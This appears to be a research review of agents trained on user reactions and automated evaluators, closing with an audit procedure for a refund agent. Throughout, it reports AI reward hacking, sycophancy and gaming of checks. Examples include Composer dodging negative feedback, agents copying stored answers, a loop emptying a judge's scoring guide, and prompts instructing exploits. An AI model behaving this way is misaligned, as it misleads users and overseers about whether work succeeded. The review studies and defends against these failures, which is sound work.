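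The third reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, reluctant acceptance, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. On the same recorded reactions from WebShop, the second reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, while the third mistook only 1.0%. The third also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. This test makes the third reader look somewhat better than it is, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers reply.

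Four of the third reader's five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than self-judgement. Over the 60 days, no more than 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. The shortage of lessons could plausibly explain the decline, but runs with even fewer lessons had held their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Kongsilp suggests testing this explanation by limiting a true-outcome agent to two lessons a day.

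Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs in which the agent learned anything, the share of failures among its lessons had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Excluding the runs trained on true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. This is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the agents start at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a reader, the agent learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and in the remaining one the agent never received a lesson. A person could have checked every first-night lesson, since there were at most six per run.

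### Customers who could not see the result

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp therefore moved the third reader to τ²-bench, where the customer sees the conversation but not the database. Before any training, the reader approved the endings of 34 out of 292 conversations, and in 20 of those the task had failed. It approved 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, for a Youden's *J* of 0.44. On airline tasks it approved 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, for a *J* of −0.24. This may be because the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers are unlikely to praise a refusal.

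The agents then learned from these reactions for 30 days, and only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. The reader had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, since the customers had sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer said "C'est parfait". The reader gave this the top score with a confidence of 0.99.

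The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs. The agents never practised telecom tasks.

| Model and evaluator | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
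| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% when the reader was the evaluator. It also fell with the true outcome, from 23% to 13%, although every lesson was correct. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the agent succeeded most often, so training may have narrowed its skills. The harm from customer thanks is therefore clearest in the larger model's airline results, where the success rate was 2% with the reader and 35% with the true outcome. Changes of less than about 10 points could be noise, and Kongsilp ran no comparison agent without learning.

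All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model might judge its own work better, and its performance might decline more slowly. But that wouldn't by itself correct an evaluator that counts a customer's mistaken thanks as a success.

### Exploits written into the prompt

Kongsilp's agents stored what they learned in weights, which a person can't read, but the shop's agent stores it in written instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether such instructions reveal an exploit. They used GEPA, which works much like the shop's nightly rewrite. One language model attempts a batch of tasks, and a second reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the first model's instructions. GEPA keeps the new version if it scores higher on the same batch, then tests the versions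 it kept on a separate set of tasks.

Each of their three tasks had a deliberately flawed reward. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer earned the reward. In the second, users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and notes on their past conversations showed whether they trusted AI or were sceptical of it. The agent was rewarded for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users good advice. The third task was to link two words through common phrases and then criticise the result. The LLM judge also read the criticism, so honest doubts could lower the score.

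The highest-scoring prompts show how much the flawed reward can differ from the true reward. "Exploit rate" is the share of opportunities in which the model used the exploit.

| Task | What the learned prompt told the model to do | Flawed reward | True reward | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hidden answer check | Choose the answer in the checking code, whatever the facts | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
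| Delusional ideas | Validate users who trust AI, correct those who don't | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

In all three tasks, prompts that led to frequent exploitation generally stated the exploit in plain words. They did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned similar exploits through reinforcement learning. Prompts that led to little exploitation mentioned the exploit less often, perhaps because the rewriting model hadn't discovered it.

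LLM judges decided whether an answer used the exploit and whether the prompt or reasoning stated it. To check them, two people each labelled 120 items under the same instructions. The judges agreed with 88% of the labels (κ = 0.76), while the two people agreed with each other on 93% (κ = 0.85). These results support the two measurements well, but the check didn't cover the judges that supplied the rewards.

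Reading the prompt can reveal behaviour that a sample of scores misses. A line telling the agent to validate trusting users is visible in the prompt even if such users are rare. Auditors can also use such a line to decide which conversations to label next. In the shop, a reviewer who saw a new instruction to confirm refunds early could pull the conversations in which the agent did so and check them against the ledger.

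An exploit written into a prompt as instructions is also easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete these instructions, which lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and reduced exploitation. The model had information about which exploit to look for, as would a person who had read the prompt.

A harmless-looking prompt is weaker evidence. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself under any instructions, so the optimised prompts did not have to forbid criticism. In rare cases a prompt produced an exploit without stating it. In most of the experiments, the rewriting model was asked to look for exploits because it had been reluctant to suggest them. A smaller comparison without that request still favoured prompts over written reasoning. However, the exploits in the tasks were simple enough to need no written reasoning, so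 the advantage may not extend to complicated ones.

### One piece of feedback and seven more attempts

Learning from feedback can also work well, especially when the feedback reflects the outcome. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, a simulated user gives each piece of work a single score and comment. The tasks involve working with files, such as analysing a spreadsheet or checking a claim in a research paper. The user is unusually well informed, because it grades the work with a detailed marking scheme that the agent never sees.

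Learning from the one scored attempt gives the agent no better attempt to copy. The researchers' method therefore makes more attempts after the user has left:

1. It saves a copy of the files before the agent starts work.
2. After the feedback arrives, the agent tries the task seven more times on fresh copies, without seeing the feedback.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the first attempt and the feedback, and writes its own marking scheme.
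4. The frozen model scores the seven attempts with that scheme, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

The scores tend to be too generous, but comparing each attempt with the group average cancels any error that all seven share. If the remaining error on each attempt is at most ε, the highest-scoring attempt is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. Adding the user's own score to the group would have made the first attempt look below average in 29 of 54 cases where the user's score marked it as clearly better than the others, because the others' scores were too generous.

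On 100 research tasks, the average attempt scored 29.9 points, the best of the seven scored 60.1, and the one the frozen model chose scored 50.2. The model's choice therefore recovered 67% of the gap between the average and the best attempt. Without the user's feedback it recovered 47%, so the feedback made the frozen model much better at judging attempts the user had never seen.

After 1,800 research tasks, a small model trained this way scored 41.2 on new tasks, up from 21.3. A standard method that used only the first attempts reached 37.0. On office tasks, the model's score rose from 40.2 to 46.8. The same marking method produced the feedback and the final scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to it. On 80 outside research tasks checked by programs, the score rose only from 35.4 to 38.6, though these tasks also differed in other ways.

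The researchers also gave the agent deliberately misleading comments on 20%, 50% or 80% of the tasks. At 80%, the model reached 29.0 after 320 tasks, compared with 28.2 without any feedback and 32.6 after 300 tasks with accurate feedback. Bad comments removed most of the benefit of feedback but did no clear harm, probably because the frozen model also read the task and its files. The numerical scores remained correct, however, so the test doesn't cover a user who mistakenly gives full marks to failed work.

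The agent could also exploit the signal. Under the standard method, it sometimes saved plain text with a Word document's file extension, and the simulated user gave the file partial credit. In the office tasks, training became unstable and the reward collapsed after about 40 steps. When a simple program gave zero to any missing or invalid file, the reward kept rising.

### Correcting the reward for measured error

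When no user knows the outcome, a team can measure its evaluator's errors and allow for them in training. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for an agent that operates desktop software. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They estimated its error rates on labelled attempts at tasks kept out of training, then replaced each verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection) with

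corrected reward = (verdict − false-accept rate) / *J*

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single verdict. With the shop evaluator's original sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.60, a pass scores (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2 and a rejection scores (0 − 0.4)/0.5 = −0.8. Correct work then averages 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, and failed work averages 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

| Success rate with a separate agent for each system | macOS | Windows | Linux |
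|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Trained on raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Trained on corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on the automatic verdicts helped on all three operating systems, and the correction added another 5.1 points on average. The reason for the extra gain is less clear, because within one operating system the correction rescales every verdict in the same way and can't change which of two attempts scores higher. The gain presumably comes from how the training algorithm responds to larger rewards and to penalties for rejected attempts. A single agent trained on all three systems gained only 1.6 points from the correction.

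Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the error rates may change as the agent improves. If the shop kept its old correction after specificity had dropped to 0.30, the average reward for a failed refund would be 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.6 instead of 0, and the agent would again be rewarded for failure.

### Learning from complaints

Kongsilp's agents performed worse when an evaluator mistook politeness for approval. Using complaints as examples of what to avoid might reduce that risk. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from a collection of real chatbot conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For each dissatisfying reply, the model being trained read the complaint and wrote a new reply. Training then made the new reply more likely relative to the old one, and the researchers repeated the process with the improved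 model.

The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. A competing method, which trained the model to imitate the satisfying replies, lowered the score to 37.9. Those replies came from older ChatGPT models, so imitating them may have hurt simply because the newer model could already do better. The comparison is therefore not strong evidence for preferring complaints to praise.

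On AlpacaEval 2, another set of chat requests, the model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusted for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of the adjusted gain came from a preliminary round of training, which raised the rate to 42.1%. That round used 491 cases in which a revised answer had satisfied a previously dissatisfied user.

LLM judges scored both benchmarks, so the results show that the judges preferred the answers, which is only indirect evidence that the answers were more correct. The method also assumes that a reply is bad if the user complains about it. If the shop's customers complain whenever the agent correctly refuses a late refund, the same training would make the agent more likely to break the refund policy.

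### Learning from people's votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used votes from real people as the signal. Ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, spent up to six days turning the same unfinished language model into an assistant. Visitors to a website and a conference then asked their own questions and voted between two anonymous answers. Each agent received the votes on its own model, between 213 and 276 comparisons, and had three more days to improve it. A second round of voting followed.

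NVIDIA's own finished version of the same model took part unchanged in both rounds as a reference. After an adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models improved relative to it, and the median gain across all ten was 28 rating points. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than the votes. The experiment can't separate the two effects because every agent received votes, and no group had the three additional days without them.

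Some agents seem to have learned that voters like longer answers. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, although nobody told the agents this. The model that gained most, by 172 points, increased its median answer from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). This may have been a real improvement, since a 61-token answer often leaves out something useful. Length wasn't the only factor, because another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

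Scores on twelve capability benchmarks changed little, and the changes had no clear relationship with the changes in people's ratings (correlation −0.19). One agent's model gained 68 points in voters' ratings but lost 18 points on Huang and colleagues' measure of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer followed the required format. It also became more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful help, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. In the first round, people had mainly asked for things like analysis, explanations and advice. If they asked for similar things in the second, few votes could have revealed the increase in harmful help.

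## Reports from deployed systems

The voters in the experiment by Huang and colleagues were trying out anonymous models. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have trained models on the reactions of people using their products for ordinary purposes, and each has published an account of the results. Wahi has published an account of loops that used an LLM judge to assess contract reviews and code. Most of this evidence comes from people who were describing their own systems and chose what to disclose.

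### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward had seemed sensible because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

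Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

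The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so higher ratings in the test would mainly have shown that the training had worked. They would have been weak evidence that the answers were more correct or useful, especially since people in laboratory studies have often rated agreeable answers highly.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many versions of a ChatGPT update and shortlisted the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

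Shortlisting may have made the problem worse. If the remaining versions were about equally capable, they would have differed mostly in style, and choosing by user preference would have favoured the most pleasing one. Neither account includes the scores needed to check this.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

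Users complained publicly as soon as the update came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and started a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The people who complained may not have been typical, and neither account shows whether average ratings fell after the release, so most users may still have liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

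The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, rather than an earlier one, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. A team that keeps old versions of an agent should check the one it plans to restore, since the fault may have developed over several updates.

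It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its own early assessment. It had also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and it thought that changes that looked beneficial separately might have caused the problem in combination. Neither account describes a test of the same update without the thumbs reward.

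A Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, says that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal evaluations of science and reasoning. Huang and colleagues similarly found that voters' ratings of most models rose while benchmark scores barely changed.

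### What OpenAI says it measures now

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about rolling back the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Later ratings could catch choices that users come to regret, but not false beliefs that they never discover. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

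OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It doesn't explain how OpenAI finds out whether users succeeded. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and HH had done well on measures including daily return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

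OpenAI now measures sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores for answers to conversations resembling real traffic, where a lower score means less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI also used the sycophancy score as a training reward, so the offline improvement partly reflects training on the measure itself. The live results are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real answers. However, if the same scorer counted the sycophantic answers in that sample, both results would leave out any kind of flattery it fails to detect. The card's section on sycophancy includes no comparison between the scorer and human labels.

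OpenAI reports how often people agreed with an automated evaluator of factual errors. An LLM judge with web access extracted claims from answers and checked them. People independently checked the same claims and agreed with the judge 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to be right about errors that people had missed.

That evidence is useful, but people checked only the claims that the judge had extracted, and inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both the judge and the people missed. The 75% figure is also hard to interpret without the base rate.

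User behaviour still influences ChatGPT through the router launched with GPT-5, which chooses the model that answers each question. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests to its standard safety review for emotional reliance and for conversations with people showing signs of delusions or mania.

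More recent announcements give more prominence to accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal questions, the updated model gave 68% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. It also says the model corrects users when agreeing wouldn't be useful.

### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained an evaluator to predict these reactions and then optimised a chat model against it. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, but Meta has enough traffic to collect many hearts.

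They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the product. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts the person sent that day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay. People who already enjoy the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

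The evaluator, called P[Love], is a small language model trained on a million examples. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues then used it to score ten past versions of the chat model, none of them directly optimised for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

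This is good evidence that P[Love] can predict which version will get more hearts, but not that it can predict which will be correct more often. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. It also sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, since users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

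Han and colleagues consider P[Love] useful for deciding which versions to release, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They warn that on its own it "would over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

To measure the effect of optimisation, they trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to P[Love] and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

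| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (higher is better) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both optimised versions had slightly more safety violations. The paper reports the larger fall in helpfulness as 16%, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. The reward model was trained on annotators' preferences, so its score is also a proxy.

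The version with the highest weight also learned to say things like "Bye! Sending Love!" when there was no reason to end the conversation. If a user typed gibberish, it might say goodbye again after every message. People often give a heart as a pleasant conversation ends, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

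The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts, although they are the most obvious exploit. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if those extra replies were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain more likely came from the generally more cheerful tone, and it was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Removing every unnecessary goodbye might therefore leave most of the shift towards pleasantness in place.

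The researchers found the goodbyes by reading conversations and then counted them. They had already checked that the model wasn't earning hearts simply by writing longer replies. They addressed the problem mainly by giving hearts less weight, and judged that a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. They acknowledge that reading conversations doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes.

Giving P[Love] more weight did bring more hearts from real users, so the evaluator remained a good guide to its target. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have prevented the fall in helpfulness. The metrics reported for the three versions don't include retention, so it isn't clear whether the extra hearts came with the long-term benefit that had helped to justify using hearts as the target.

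### Cursor's live training

Cursor sells a code editor with a coding agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop that takes about five hours, much faster than the shop's nightly rewrite. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions.

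Such a short cycle has a statistical advantage because nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained rather than an older one that behaved differently. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation. Even fresh data is noisy enough to require large batches.

They report the following changes from A/B testing of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
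|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The account includes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it is unclear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Both changes are plausible signs of better work, but neither shows that the code was correct. These measures are also close to the signals Composer is trained on, because part of its reward depends on its edits. The separate tests give some protection against a loss of coding ability, but the account includes no check of the user signals against verified correctness.

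Composer learned two ways to avoid negative feedback. The first was to make invalid tool calls, such as an invalid command to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training system discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so those failures never counted against the agent. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Suppose a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent does better by asking a question, even when the request is clear. With these rewards, the agent would still make edits that were more likely than not to be kept. In Cursor's system, however, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed,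 and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling sharply if the company had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that real users also make exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code, so each attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report.

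Their examples give this argument little support. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the unnecessary questions and don't say how anyone noticed the invalid tool calls. Both behaviours worked by avoiding the point at which a user's reaction would have counted against the agent. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but an audit has to find out whether the reward does capture what users want.

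The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument, because users exposed the flattery within days after OpenAI's tests had missed it. But the flattery was easy to see in the replies. Users in the earlier A/B test had seemed to like the same model, judging by the ratings and usage that OpenAI recorded. Public complaints can alert a company to a problem that it had measured as a success, but they help only if the company is willing to act on them.

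Users are less likely to expose failures that take time to appear. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw might go unnoticed for months. If a bug took as long to discover as the jacket customer's missing refund, Cursor could release 43 new versions before anyone noticed it. However, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result.

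### Wahi's catalogue of evaluator failures

Wahi ran prompt-rewriting loops on ten sets of test cases, nine from contract and compliance review and one from code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure, but the catalogue lists twelve, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that would eventually run out of memory and crash. A human expert gave it 1. |
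| Faults in the scoring software or metric | A scoring program crashed because correct answers arrived in an unexpected format. |
| Errors in the reference labels | A contract without required tax clauses had the label "compliant". |
| Reward hacking | Agents copied answers from stored results of earlier evaluations. |

In an early prototype, an optimisation loop modified an LLM judge to bring its ratings of code closer to the reference scores. The loop replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge then returned text without any ratings. Instead of reporting an error, the scoring software gave every item a default rating of 3 out of 5. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the acceptance gate treated the placeholder as an improvement, and only a human audit caught the fault.

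Giving every program the same rating can score better on this metric than using a real judge. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge's average error is 1 point. Rating every program 3 gives an average error of only 0.5, but doesn't show which programs are better. A gate that also checked whether the ratings varied, or whether they ranked the programs correctly, would have rejected the empty guide.

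In one contract-review system, the software that imported human reviews looked for a particular piece of text. If that text was missing, the software recorded the contract as having no violation, even when the reviewer's comment described one. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses in one such contract and was marked wrong. The optimisation loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the faulty label. Anyone who read the reviewer's comment alongside the label could have seen the contradiction.

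In another loop, the rewriting model learned which terms the judge rewarded in an explanation and instructed the agent to include them every time. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

Rewriting the judge's instructions brought little improvement. Over six rounds on 54 code repositories, the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3% and was 42.6% after the fifth round. In the last round, Wahi required the judge to give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This change is easy to try, but the evidence that it works is weak, because the judge matched the reference scores on only three more repositories than at the start (28 compared with 25), in a single run. Wahi nevertheless presents it as the only reliable gain.

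Wahi found that the judge agreed with 80% of the labels on a 15-repository tuning set but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. People assigned 15 of the 54 labels, and a model assigned the other 39. If the tuning set was the 15 repositories that people had labelled, the judge matched 12 of those labels and 16 of the rest, so the drop could be due to overfitting, the change from human to model labels, or both.

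### Mechanical checks and canary cases

Wahi's main remedy is to limit the authority of every language model in the loop. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. None of them can apply it. Before the review, a program checks the change against fixed rules:

- It adds no more than one example.
- It makes no more than two edits to the instructions, or five if the first model has called for a larger restructuring.
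- It doesn't tell the agent to read files, run commands or search for outside information.
- The prompt still works with the scoring software and asks for the same form of output.

If the change fails any of these checks, the program rejects it regardless of the reviewing model's verdict. If the change passes both the checks and the review, the system adds it to the prompt, reruns the training cases, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

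In about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports testing a change before keeping it, because a careful review of the wording didn't predict the effect. The 13 also include the empty scoring guide, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

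The count doesn't establish how accurate the checks are, because Wahi doesn't report how many harmful changes passed or how many of the rejected ones would have helped. At least two rejections occurred partly because the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples than the checking program did.

Mechanical checks also can't make up for a bad source of truth. Rerunning the cases would not have saved the tax rules, because the pass rate depended on the same corrupted labels. For free-form contract work, an LLM judge decides which cases pass, so a change that exploits the judge could get through even though the comparison of pass rates is mechanical. The shop would have the same problem if its gate applied a strict numerical rule to an evaluator's satisfaction scores and never checked the ledger.

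A canary case is a test that no honest agent should be able to pass, because its reference answer is wrong or absurd. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when an authoring mistake in one contract case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents scored 47 out of 47 on the set containing that case, which showed that they were copying stored answers. The same agents scored 68.1% without file access. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

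Canary cases take little work to set up and can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the agent found the answers. They would not detect an agent that had learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly whether or not they are correct, and an agent that copied answers selectively might avoid them. For the shop, a canary could be a test refund whose stored answer contains a deliberately impossible amount. An agent that reported that amount would probably have read the answer instead of working it out.

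Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the models that propose changes. On the largest set, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged set often changed the result by one case.

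### Rates, causes and unreported successes

These accounts can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar systems have run without trouble. OpenAI withdrew one of the five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness that it had released in about a year. Counting only withdrawals may have missed other failures, since Altman also called an earlier update too sycophantic and none of the earlier updates had been tested for sycophancy before release. Wahi likewise warns against using the catalogue to estimate how common each failure is, because it records problems that came up during other work.

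Meta's account gives the strongest evidence about causes. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and users were randomly assigned to them, so the weight almost certainly caused the difference in the rate of hearts. Cursor's A/B tests can show that one version did better than another, but not which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of each is harder to isolate.

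The wider effects on users are even harder to attribute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. But HH was in general use for only a few days, and the first worrying emails had already reached OpenAI in March. The investigation doesn't compare these users with similar people who used a less agreeable model, so it can't be used to work out how many of the crises any one update caused.

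Companies may not report successful uses of feedback because the results seem unremarkable or they want to keep their methods private. A company might have trained on thumbs ratings for years, confirmed steady improvement against correct answers, and never published the result. Failures can also go unreported, particularly when neither users nor metrics reveal them. If the refund agent learned to hide failed payments, the shop might see only rising satisfaction and report the feedback loop as a success.

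## Running human-labelled audits on a deployed agent

The companies have published little about how often a user's reaction matched a verified outcome in the same conversation. A team can measure this for its own agent by labelling a few hundred live conversations. An audit of the shop's refund agent could go as follows.

1. Write down the outcome that counts. Labellers can check whether the correct amount reached the customer, or whether the agent correctly refused under that day's policy. They can't check "good service" without each inventing a standard.
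2. Draw a random sample of live conversations handled by the current version, including those in which the customer never reacted. Remove test traffic first. When Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, first sampled 120 sessions with a business-analysis agent, 13 came from one internal account.
3. Add extra cases in which the evaluator and another check disagree, such as a grateful customer and an error in the payment log. Record how many such cases exist in total.
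4. Give labellers the evidence that customers lack: the agent's tool calls, the order, the policy, the ledger and any later chats.
5. Hide the evaluator's score and the version of the agent.
6. Have two people label each conversation separately and a third settle disagreements. Keep the original verdicts, because they show how reliable the labels are.
7. Set the pass criterion before anyone sees the results.

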